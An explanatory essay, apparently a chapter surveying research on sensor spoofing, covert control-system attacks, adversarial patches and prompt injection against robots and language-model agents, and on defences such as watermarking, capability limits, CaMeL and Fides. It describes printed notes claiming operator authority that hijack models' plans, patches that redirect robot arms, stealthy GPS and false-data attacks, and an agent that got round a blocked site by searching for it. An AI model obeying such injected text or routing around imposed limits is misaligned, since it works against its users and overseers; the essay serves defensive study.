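| 10 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.998 | 10.004 |

The operator's screen shows the cart moving smoothly to its target. After ten steps the cart is actually ten units away, and the gap grows by one unit at every step.

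A natural check compares each change in the reading with the command that should have caused it, using r(k) = y(k+1) − y(k) − u(k), which should be zero. If the attacker altered only the commands, r(k) would be +1 at every step, and if the attacker altered only the readings, it would be −1. Either change alone would trigger an alarm immediately, but together they give exactly zero. Two teams that relied on this check, one to find false sensor readings and the other to find corrupted motors, would both conclude that their part of the system was sound.

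The attacker needs to know only how an added command affects the reading, not the controller's rule or the cart's starting position. On a real machine, the attacker would know this imperfectly, and the errors would leave traces. Stuxnet replayed earlier readings, so its makers did not have to calculate the effect of each command, but the readings would have looked wrong if the operators had changed anything.

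According to *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin, 2025), a covert attacker who wants to hide arbitrary commands must corrupt every sensor that those commands eventually affect, but can ignore the rest. This requirement is weaker than the one proposed by some earlier researchers, who held that the attacker must control every sensor and actuator and know the whole system. Defenders can identify the affected sensors by calculating each sensor's relative degree, which is the number of steps before an injected command reaches it, or infinity if the command never does.

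Taheri and colleagues applied the test to a linear model of a fighter aircraft with four control inputs and three sensors. The first input affects only the first sensor, so an attacker needs to corrupt only those two channels. In their simulation, the aircraft's state ran out of control while the readings stayed near zero. Each of the other three inputs affects all three sensors, so an attacker who wants to send arbitrary commands through any of them must corrupt every sensor.

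An attacker who controls fewer sensors may still succeed. If two corrupted actuators have opposite effects on an uncorrupted sensor, the attacker can choose commands whose effects cancel, so the sensor shows no change. Securing a single sensor may therefore not prevent every covert attack.

### Coding the commands

Taheri and colleagues propose a defence that makes such balancing fail. An encoder beside the controller scrambles the commands before they travel over the network, and a decoder beside the machine restores them, so the machine performs as before. Commands that an attacker injects on the way pass only through the decoder, which spreads them over several actuators. An attack on one channel then disturbs parts of the machine that the attacker meant to leave alone.

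The scheme needs one secure command channel and two secure sensor channels, but the code does not need to be secret. An attacker who knew the code and controlled every command channel could encode false commands, and the decoder would restore them as the attacker intended. Securing one command channel prevents this. The designers choose the decoder so that if an injected command leaves one of the secure sensors undisturbed when it first takes effect, it must disturb the other a step later.

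In the aircraft simulation, Taheri and colleagues secured the first input and the first two sensors. Without the code, an attacker could still hide an attack by balancing commands on the other three inputs so that the two secure sensors registered nothing, and by falsifying the third sensor. Adding the code made the attack appear in the readings. The proof ignores noise, though the simulation included it.

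The defence reveals an attack but does not block it, so somebody still has to respond. It also protects only the stretch between encoder and decoder. An attacker inside the motor controller, where Stuxnet was, is past the decoder and can give the motor false commands directly. Still, securing three channels takes far fewer resources than securing all of them. It is hard to see how separate teams would arrive at this solution, because the right decoder depends on the machine's dynamics, which commands are exposed and which sensors are secure.

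### Testing the sensors with a secret signal

Watermarking tests whether the sensors are responding to the real machine. The actuator adds a small random signal to each command, and the defender checks whether the readings reflect it. Suppose the cart's motor adds 0.1 or −0.1 to each move, according to a coin toss. A replayed recording doesn't depend on these tosses, so over 20 steps without noise, it would match all of them by luck about once in a million times.

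The signal has to be secret. *Dynamic Watermarking (2016)* explains why, using a machine with one trustworthy actuator and one sensor controlled by an attacker. An attacker who knows the controller's rule can work out each command from the false readings they have sent, simulate a machine that obeys those commands, and report the simulated position instead of the real one. Once the actuator adds private random numbers to the commands, the attacker no longer knows the full command and cannot tell the added signal apart from the random disturbances that affect any real machine.

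Real readings are noisy, so the defender looks for a correlation over many steps instead of an exact match. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests (2019)* describes the aim as detecting every sensor attack above a chosen size. Smaller attacks may go undetected, and the added signal makes the machine jitter slightly even without an attack.

A covert attack on the cart defeats the watermark. The attacker subtracts only their own added moves from the reported position, so when the secret signal makes the motor add 0.1, the true and reported positions both move by an extra 0.1. The sensors therefore pass the test, and the attacker does not need to know the signal.

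In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) prove that if an attack on any linear system leaves no trace in the readings, adding a test signal will not expose it. This is because the readings are the sum of the system's response to the attack and its response to the test signal. Because test signals do expose replayed recordings, Pasqualetti and his colleagues conclude that replay is not the worst attack a defender should plan for.

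Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the machine could have produced the same readings in normal operation from some starting state. This definition is close to Alglave and Cousot's argument about guards that cannot distinguish two worlds. A monitor that examines each set of readings in isolation cannot detect any attack on the machine's motion, because every position looks possible by itself. Evading detection is much harder when the monitor watches over time and knows the dynamics, because it can then detect movements the machine could not have made. Even so, Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an attack that steals water from a reservoir in a model water network without either monitor being able to detect it.

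Watermarking thus relies on actuation to test perception. The motor's secret signal is good evidence about the sensors if the motor is sound, but if an attacker may also control the motor's commands, the test could pass even when both the sensors and the motor are corrupt.

Where a defender checks can matter as much as which signal they check. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, report that detectors do better when they examine the input residual, the difference between a command and what the control rule would prescribe for the estimated state. In the cart example, this check would expose the attack if it ran beside the motor and measured the true position independently. At step 10 the motor receives a command of 0.998, but the rule prescribes −5.002 for a cart at 10.004. A check in the control room would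 miss the attack because it receives the false readings. The local check needs trusted hardware at the machine and a sensor connection that the attacker cannot alter.

### When false readings are enough

The covert attack on the cart needed access to the commands. But if a machine is unstable without constant correction, like an upright pendulum, an attacker who controls all its sensors can do severe damage with false readings alone, without setting off an alarm.

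In the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), any error doubles at each step unless the controller corrects it. The controller sends u(k) = −1.5 times the reading, which would normally halve the error at each step. The attacker subtracts 0.001 from the first reading and doubles the amount subtracted at every step after that. The reported state still follows the machine's equation exactly and settles towards zero as expected. The difference between the true and reported states follows the same equation with no control input, so it keeps doubling. The true state is about 1 after ten steps and more than 1,000 after twenty.

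The actuators carry out every command correctly. A watermark would not expose the attack, because the reading still contains the machine's full response to it. The only trace is the first change of 0.001, which noise can easily hide. On the cart, where errors do not grow by themselves, the same attack could hide only a fixed offset, so the attacker would gain almost nothing.

Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, extend this to nonlinear machines, where doubling a command need not double its effect. Their attacker controls every sensor and, in the stronger version, also knows the machine's dynamics, true state and commands. They prove that a machine is vulnerable if two conditions hold. First, when the controller is active, any two runs under the same disturbances converge exponentially. Second, without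 feedback, runs that receive the same inputs and start almost together can drift arbitrarily far apart.

Engineers aim for the first condition, a controller that converges, and many useful machines meet the second because they are naturally unstable. The controller's convergence makes the false readings look increasingly like a normal run, while the machine's instability drives the true state away from normal. Khazraei and Pajic show that if the system with its estimator also converges in this way, the estimates approach those of an undisturbed run. Their definition of stealth covers every possible detector, so a better alarm using the same readings cannot solve the problem.

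### Controllers that use cameras

Position has to be inferred from a camera's image, so an attacker has to supply a whole false image. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) assume an attacker can replace each image with one showing the scene from a slightly shifted position, and alter the other sensors' readings to match. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's true alarm rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than ε.

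An attacker can design an attack without considering the controller if both the machine and the controller are linear, but not if the machine is nonlinear. Khazraei and colleagues find that the faster the controller makes a nonlinear machine settle, the stronger the guarantee that the attack will stay hidden. A control team that makes the machine settle faster may therefore weaken the defence of its sensors without changing them.

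Accurate perception can have a similar effect. In one of their results, the attacker's guarantee of stealth gets stronger as the image-reading network's error shrinks, because a precise network makes the false scene behave as predictably as the real one. Making perception worse on purpose would be a bad defense, because the machine would then perform badly every day. But a team that measures only accuracy could improve its score while making the machine easier to attack.

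Khazraei and colleagues simulated a car that used a camera and a neural network to stay in its lane at 25 metres per second. The attack began with a false offset of 0.001 in position and in heading. At that speed, a heading error of this size would make the car drift sideways by 2.5 centimetres per second, or about 75 centimetres in half a minute. The false images showed the car near the centre of the lane while the real car left the lane. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it, when about 5% of their checks gave false alarms. In a second simulation, false images made a controller let a pendulum fall.

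In these simulations, Khazraei and colleagues assume a very capable attacker who knows the machine's dynamics and has altered the camera's firmware or intercepted its connection. They doubt that anyone could produce the false images by shining light at a sensor. If the attacker lacks a good running estimate of the machine's true state, an attack on a nonlinear machine becomes easier to detect the further it pushes the machine. The theorems give sufficient conditions for attacks to exist, so a machine that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

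Pajic recommends adding new kinds of sensors and choosing security measures that suit each platform in *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, a set of slides summarising his group's work. The mathematics supports adding sensors if at least one is beyond the attacker's reach. In the doubling example, one trusted sensor would show the true state growing from 0.001 to 1 within ten steps, and the defender would not need a majority to know which reading to believe.

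## What does sensor spoofing do to robots, drones and vehicles?

In Khazraei and colleagues' simulations, the attacker had altered a camera's firmware or intercepted its connection. A roadside attacker can change only the light, sound or radio waves that reach the sensor. Researchers have tested what such attacks can do to cars, autopilots and robot arms.

### Why encryption does not help

Engineers can encrypt the link between a sensor and a computer and have the sensor sign each reading to prevent tampering in transit. Both measures protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Secure Perception* defines "field attacks" as attacks on the electromagnetic, magnetic or acoustic fields that sensors measure. These attacks work even when a machine's software, data and communications are secure, because the sensor accurately measures a false signal and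 then signs the reading.

A physical signal can be signed only if it has a sender. Satellites could sign their broadcasts, but Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, note that civilian satellite-navigation signals carry no source authentication. A lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, can mark those pulses. A gyroscope measures its own rotation, so its signal has no sender.

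The Texas group also argues that spoofing is physically difficult, because an attacker has to reach the sensor from a distance and overpower or imitate the real signal while the vehicle moves. The group compares this with the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It looks for tests that remain hard to fool when the readings are noisy.

### From a false signal to a wrong movement

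*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes how false sensor signals make a vehicle move. The autopilot combines its sensors' readings into an estimate of position, speed and orientation. It compares this estimate with where the vehicle should be, then sends commands to reduce the difference. If false signals shift a hovering drone's estimated position ten metres north, the autopilot flies the drone ten metres south.

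| Sensor | What it measures | False signal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Position | Counterfeit radio signals | The vehicle leaves its course |
| Gyroscope, accelerometer | Rotation, acceleration | Sound | The vehicle tilts or loses balance |
| Optical-flow sensor | Motion over the ground | Projected images | The vehicle moves unsteadily |
| Magnetometer | Heading | Electromagnetic interference | The vehicle points the wrong way |
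| Lidar | Distance to surroundings | Laser pulses | Objects vanish or appear |

A wrong orientation estimate can bring a drone down within seconds, whereas a wrong position estimate may do no harm until the drone reaches an obstacle or a boundary.

Lidar spoofing can also make a vehicle miscalculate its own location. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated this on a real robot during a long drive. Self-driving cars often need to know their position to within centimetres, because the lane markings are usually less than a metre away.

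Whether a false lidar reading causes a collision depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, breaks each attack into a chain of steps and conditions. To hide an object, the attacker has to sustain the false signal, and the software has to give the lidar more weight than the other sensors when it combines their readings. If the software relies on a camera's detection of the object instead, the attack fails.

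### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Before 2025, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing only against stationary or very slow targets. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested it at road speeds. Their device, placed beside a private road, located an approaching car's lidar with an infrared camera and aimed lasers at the lidar from about 110 metres away. A person stood ten metres from the device and two metres to the side of the lane. The car drove towards the person four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and the researchers counted how often the lidar's detection software missed the person.

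At 60 km/h, the attack made the software miss the person at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers take 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. They began measuring at 70 metres, so the attack hid the person for most of the last three seconds in which the car could still have stopped. Without the attack, the software detected the person every time between 40 and 10 metres, and 89% of the time between 50 and 40 metres. Driving faster did not make the attack less effective.

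Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, a simple form of authentication. They send pulses in pairs, vary the interval between them, and reject reflections with the wrong interval. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack for these lidars. At 60 km/h it hid the person every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The lower figure is hard to interpret because this lidar's software missed the person about half the time in that range even without an attack. Stronger authentication would require more pulses and therefore more laser power, which could injure people's eyes.

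Sato and colleagues tested spoofing on a development vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, because a car driven by a human or an ordinary control system doesn't show how self-driving software would respond. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, at no more than 5 km/h, it drove into it. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended.

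No test combined road speed with self-driving software, and the collision test used an older lidar and lidar-based object detection. The researchers think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible. That seems right for a car that relies mainly on lidar, but one that also detects obstacles with cameras or radar might still brake.

### One drone, from attack to recovery

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a drone could recover from false readings of its height. The example comes from Iran's claim to have used a cyber-attack to force an American surveillance drone to land.

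Suppose a drone is hovering at 30 metres when an attacker's false satellite signals start to raise its reported height. The autopilot commands a descent to bring the reported height back to 30 metres. If the attacker keeps raising it, the drone keeps descending until it lands.

The drone can detect the attack by comparing its commands with its sensor readings. If the autopilot commands a two-metre descent and the reported height does not fall, either the reading is false or the motors did not carry out the command. Another sensor, such as a barometer, can show which. If the barometer registers the descent, the satellite receiver's reading is probably false.

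The autopilot then discards the satellite height and uses a "virtual sensor" instead, which is a height predicted from the last trusted height, the commands sent since then and a physical model of the drone. A separate recovery controller takes over from the normal one and returns the drone to a safe height. Engineers call this pairing of controllers a simplex architecture.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues built two versions. The first relies on predictions alone, in case every sensor is false, while the second uses every sensor except the suspect one. In their tests, the first version returned the drone to the safe range faster and more accurately than two earlier methods, and the second did slightly better than the first.

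Predictions become less accurate over time. If the model doesn't account for a wind that pushes the drone down at 0.2 metres per second, the predicted height will be six metres too high after 30 seconds. A drone that relies on predictions alone therefore needs to land or get a trustworthy sensor reading soon.

A drone recovering from spoofing also needs somewhere safe to go, and current methods require operators to choose safe areas before the flight. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose using an AI model to choose a landing site from the drone's camera images, such as an empty roof rather than a crowded one. A separate program would check that the site was safe and reachable. They had not yet evaluated this design. It would make recovery depend on the camera, which an attacker might also be able to fool.

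### Why a recovery can still break the rules

A drone can survive an attack and still fly somewhere it is not allowed to go. Dash and colleagues showed this with an earlier recovery method on a drone flying in a circle at 30 metres. The drone had to stay inside a geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted area), within a ten-metre operating boundary, and above 25 metres.

When the researchers spoofed the drone's GPS, the recovery controller prevented a crash but let the drone cross both boundaries. When they attacked the gyroscope, the drone dived until the controller recovered it at 15 metres. The drone then flew on at that height, ten metres below the minimum, where it could have hit obstacles that the minimum was meant to avoid.

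One reason is that engineers had designed the recovery controller to keep the drone flying, without building in the limits of its mission. A second reason is that even with those limits built in, the drone could still break them if its sensor readings were false. A geofence restricts what the drone does, but it relies on the drone's estimated position. If that estimate is false, the drone can cross the real boundary while its estimated position stays inside. A minimum height has the same weakness if the height reading is false.

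SpecGuard (Dash et al., 2024) addresses both problems. It reconstructs the drone's state from data recorded earlier, which reduces the error that the attack introduces. Its controller learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards based on how well it complied with each limit. Even without attacks, a controller trained with a pass-or-fail reward broke limits in more than 25% of cases, while SpecGuard broke none.

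Under attack, SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of cases and stayed within all limits in 87.5%. On real vehicles, it recovered more than 90% of the time and stayed within the limits 90% of the time. Compared with five earlier methods, it recovered about twice as often and broke limits about a fifth as often.

The researchers allowed the attacker to falsify only one sensor at a time, because interfering with several sensors on a moving vehicle is difficult. They also left out attacks on lidar, radar and cameras. SpecGuard's results therefore provide little evidence about a car that faces the attack Sato and colleagues used, or about a drone when several sensors are attacked at once.

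### Do more sensors solve the problem?

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem gives the number of sensors a machine needs if an attacker can falsify some of them. But sensors that depend on the same signal can fail together, as Dan Air's two GPS receivers probably did. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), a package of gyroscopes and accelerometers, is a more independent check because it does not receive radio signals.

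An IMU tracks movement well for a short time, but its errors accumulate. GPS readings arrive less often but do not drift in this way. Autopilots usually combine the two with a form of Kalman filter, which uses the IMU to predict the position and then corrects the prediction whenever a GPS reading arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the reading counts. The autopilot can use the same difference to detect spoofing. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, give the standard test:

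T = (reading − prediction)² / (S × G²)

S is the variance the autopilot predicts for the difference, and G sets how much deviation it allows. If T is greater than 1, the autopilot treats the reading as abnormal.

An attacker can stay below that limit by shifting the estimate gradually. Suppose K is 0.1 and the autopilot tolerates a difference of five metres. A false reading one metre from the prediction gives T = (1/5)² = 0.04, which raises no alarm, but it moves the estimate by ten centimetres. The next false reading can be one metre from the new prediction. After 100 such readings, the estimate is ten metres off, and T has never exceeded 0.04.

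To do this, the attacker has to know roughly what the autopilot predicts, even as the vehicle turns and accelerates. Jung and Yoon attach a spoofing device with its own IMU to the vehicle. The device senses the same movements and feeds these measurements, along with its own false readings, into a similar filter, so its estimate stays close to the autopilot's.

In their experiment, T never exceeded 0.014. Because T is squared, the false readings produced at most about 12% of the difference the autopilot would tolerate. T stayed below 0.5 even when the researchers added a large false displacement. Without the feedback, the two estimates drifted apart and T rose far above the limit of 1, so the inertial check caught the attack.

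Jung and Yoon simulated GPS spoofing in a bench test. They moved two autopilot controllers together and sent the false positions over a telemetry radio, because regulations prohibit broadcasting counterfeit GPS signals. The result shows that someone who has had physical access to a vehicle may be able to evade its inertial check. A remote attacker would need another way to track the vehicle's movements, such as precise radar.

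Drones that fly in a group can also measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the positions they report. This works well if an attacker spoofs one drone. Park and Yoo consider an attacker who slowly shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount. If three drones in a line are really at 0, 10 and 20 metres and report 5, 15 and 25, the distances between them still match, and adding more drones to the line would not change this.

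One such check flagged only 1.7% of cases in Park and Yoo's simulations, below its 5% false-alarm rate. But earlier work they cite found that a coordinated spoofer can shift at most nine receivers exactly, and that spoofing a larger swarm would require transmitters spread over a wide area.

The drones' IMUs helped reveal the attack. A monitor that tracked the differences between predicted and reported positions over time detected the attack in all 20 runs at each speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, and gave a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. The autopilot's built-in check, like the one in Jung and Yoon's experiment, raised no alarm.

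After detecting the attack, the swarm still needs its correct position. Park and Yoo give some drones an "anchor", a source of absolute position that does not depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The other drones can then work out their positions from the measured distances. When false signals had shifted the swarm by about ten metres, this method located the drones without anchors with a median error of 0.39 metres.

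Anchors can drift too. If an anchor may drift at a rate γ during a flight of length T, the detector has to tolerate an error of γT. In the worst case, the drift also happens to hide another γT of the attack. An attack that starts at time t_s and moves the swarm at speed v is therefore detectable only if v(T − t_s) is greater than 2γT, or

v > 2γ / (1 − t_s/T)

The threshold is about 2.7 centimetres per second for a 400-second flight with a drift of one centimetre per second and an attack that starts after 100 seconds. An attack just below that rate could move the swarm almost eight metres. In the simulations, noise raised the threshold further, and errors shared by several anchors sharply reduced detection. An extra sensor is therefore most useful if it fails for different reasons from the others and uses a reference the attacker cannot move.

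### Robots with one network from image to motion

A drone's autopilot has separate values for its sensor reading, its prediction and its command, so engineers can compare them. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a movement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) write this as a = f(x, l) in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, where x is the image, l the instruction and a the action. Such a network can direct a robot to pick up a cup without producing an explicit estimate of where the cup is.

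Wang and colleagues attacked such models with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to disrupt a neural network. The attacker could use the model's internal information to design the patch but could not change the model or command the robot. The attacker also had access to only the first part of a task, typically 40 frames. The researchers optimised the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm into sharply curved movements.

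In simulation, with patches designed from the first 40 frames, the robot failed in about 72% to 90% of attempts, depending on the type of task. The attack also reportedly reduced success markedly in tests on real robots.

Other patches can steer a robot as well as make it fail. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers told a small SO-101 arm to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a Franka arm moved to a position the attacker chose and stopped whenever a patch was in its camera's view. It resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch.

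It is hard to tell whether perception failed in the arm that took the watch. The network may have mistaken the watch for the bee, or the patch may have altered the movement without any such mistake. Perception integrity concerns the state an agent acts on, and this network does not output that state. The motors carried out the network's output, but neither that output nor the arm's movement shows where the error began.

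Written instructions in a scene cause a different problem. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied models that plan a robot's actions in words and leave the movements to other software. They photographed a real workspace with a robot arm, coloured baskets and plastic fruit, then asked each model to plan how to put fruit in the blue basket. Some photographs included a printed note with a conflicting instruction. No robot carried out the plans.

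Across 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Ordinary labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked. All three models are older, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

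The models had usually read the notes correctly, and their written explanations referred to them in 99.9% of the successful attacks. More accurate perception would not have prevented these failures. It might have made Qwen more vulnerable, since Qwen's resistance seems to have come mainly from giving less weight to text in the scene.

Covering all text in the photographs reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, but this would be a poor solution for a robot that has to read medicine labels or parcel addresses. When the models were told to ignore written instructions, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against GPT-4o and close to 0% of the time against the other two.

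*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that corrupt a sensor's signal from attacks that use text the sensor reads correctly. More robust perception can help with the first kind. For the second, a robot needs to determine where the text came from and what its source is allowed to tell the robot to do, much as the shopkeeper's agent needed to determine that a customer had written the review.

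### Where can anyone still check perception?

*SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of robots built on large AI models, divides a robot into modules. Perception produces observations, planning produces a plan, a policy turns the plan into an action, and control software turns the action into motor commands. A vision-language-action model combines planning and policy, so engineers can inspect its input images and output actions but may find no readable plan in between.

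Checking incoming images can expose some attacks. For example, a depth sensor might reveal that someone has replaced the camera's picture with a false one. A printed patch is harder to catch this way because it is a real object that the camera records accurately.

A safety filter on a robot arm's movements can stop the arm from moving too fast or hitting someone. It would be unlikely to stop the arm from picking up a watch when the user asked for a toy bee, because picking up the watch is no more dangerous. To detect the mistake, the filter would need data on which object the user had asked for and which one the arm was approaching.

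Liu, Guo and colleagues note that the network's internal representations are among the few things researchers can still inspect before the robot acts. But these representations are long lists of numbers whose meaning is often unclear and can change between models, so they are a poor substitute for a reported position. The survey calls for new security interfaces that would make such models easier to observe.

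Engineers could instead add back a separate perception system. Before the gripper closes, an independent object detector could identify the object in front of the gripper and compare it with the instruction. This check would flag the watch as the wrong object unless the patch also fooled the detector.

Patches designed to disrupt one model can also disrupt others. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using one robot model and tested it in simulation on four others, without using any information about their internals. The patch reduced the average success rate of one of the four, π0, from 93% to about 24%, while a random pattern of the same size reduced it only to 76%. All five models control robot arms, so an ordinary object detector might respond differently.

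A printed pattern would not affect a check that does not use images, such as weighing an object after a robot arm grips it. The arm would already have picked up the wrong object by then, but it could still put it down.

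## How far do limits on permissions protect an agent from false observations?

An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger cannot undo the mistake, unlike a robot arm that picks up the wrong toy and can put it down again. The case for securing actions first is that a deceived agent cannot use permissions it does not have. If the agent cannot access the customer list or send mail outside the company, a malicious web page cannot make it leak the list, even if the page fools the model.

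This argument matters for language models because nobody has a reliable way to stop prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist or detect it, but both methods sometimes fail. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on an agent's authority every time, but the limit makes the agent less capable. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper that recommends accepting this loss and building agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

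*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) tested a limit of this kind by assuming that the attacker had already taken over the agent completely. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Instead of deceiving a model, the researchers ran 12 scripts that directly pursued an attacker's goals, such as deleting projects or stealing access tokens. Their filter allowed the browser to read and write issues, and it blocked all 12 attacks. This result was close to guaranteed because every attack needed an action that the filter forbade, but the filter would block those actions whatever deception led to them.

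### Capabilities and the confused deputy

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described how programs could share a computer safely by holding capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a block of memory, and determines what its holder may do with it. A program can use only the objects on its own list of capabilities, and it cannot forge an entry.

In most operating systems, by contrast, any program can name any file, and the system then checks whether the program, or the user running it, has permission. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory,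 and the compiler overwrote it.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Adding checks to the compiler would have been a poor remedy, because its programmers would have had to know about every sensitive file, including files that did not exist yet. The compiler held some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and a file name does not indicate which to use.

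Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a fix in which a separate launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and hands the compiler the open file instead of a name. If the launcher cannot open the billing file, it cannot hand that file to the compiler. The computer scientist Mark Miller argues more generally that an object's name and the permission to use it should be passed together. GNU's *confused deputy*, a short note on the problem, likewise traces the problem to separating the two.

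Capabilities do not help if a program properly holds two of them and untrusted data determines which one it uses. An agent with permission to pay either of two suppliers can still pay the wrong one after reading a false invoice. Preventing this requires control over how data influences decisions. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally relates freedom from confused-deputy attacks to the integrity of information flows.

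### Why a click is hard to restrict

A click, like the file name at Tymshare, identifies a target without carrying the permission to act on it. In click(x, y), the coordinates refer to whatever is at that point on the screen, and the logged-in session supplies the authority. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under it. By contrast, send_email(to, subject, body) includes the recipient, so a program can check it without looking at the screen.

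A useful restriction must apply where the action has a stable meaning. Meng and colleagues note that a rule permitting clicks at (246, 1023) means little, because the same point can hold a different button on another page or at another screen resolution. Blocking a whole tool may not work either. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

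### One email task in CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A planner reads the user's request and can use tools. A perception model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the planner never receives its free-form answers. Ordinary software passes the data between them.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", extends this pattern. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In Willison's account, the work proceeds as follows:

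1. The planner sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the perception model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The perception model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
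4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

The planner finishes the program before the agent opens the email, so an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox cannot add a step. This property is called control-flow integrity, and it means the agent executes only actions in the trusted plan.

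CaMeL's labels record where data came from and who may read it. They address a weakness that CaMeL's designers found in Willison's original pattern. An attacker's email might give a false address for Bob. The perception model would return it, and the assistant would send the reminder to the attacker without departing from the plan. In CaMeL, the policy check stops the message or refers it to the user. This protects data-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot set security-critical values except as the plan allows. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but they differ from Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities, which point to objects.

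CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with malicious instructions planted in the data. In the revised version of their paper, they report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks. But someone still has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

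The design also works poorly when the untrusted data contains the task itself. If a user says "do what Alice's email asks", the planner cannot write the program without reading the email.

### Three other places to put the check

**Fides.** Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a design from Microsoft that plans one action at a time. It labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything that combines the two becomes U. Under its strictest rule, a consequential tool call can proceed only if

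label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T

where ⊔ combines labels. The call fails if even one part of it is untrusted.

For an ordinary agent, this works like Biba's low-water mark policy, in that the agent can do little more after reading one untrusted message. When Costa and colleagues applied their policies to a basic agent using GPT-4o, its success on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%. Fides stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass along without reading, which let it complete 47.6% of the tasks under the same policies.

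Sometimes the planner needs to know what an email contains. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar event, Fides can have a separate model read the email and answer only yes or no. This is an endorsement, a narrow exception to the rule against untrusted influence. A yes or no cannot carry a malicious instruction, but a deceptive email can still lead the model to give the wrong answer.

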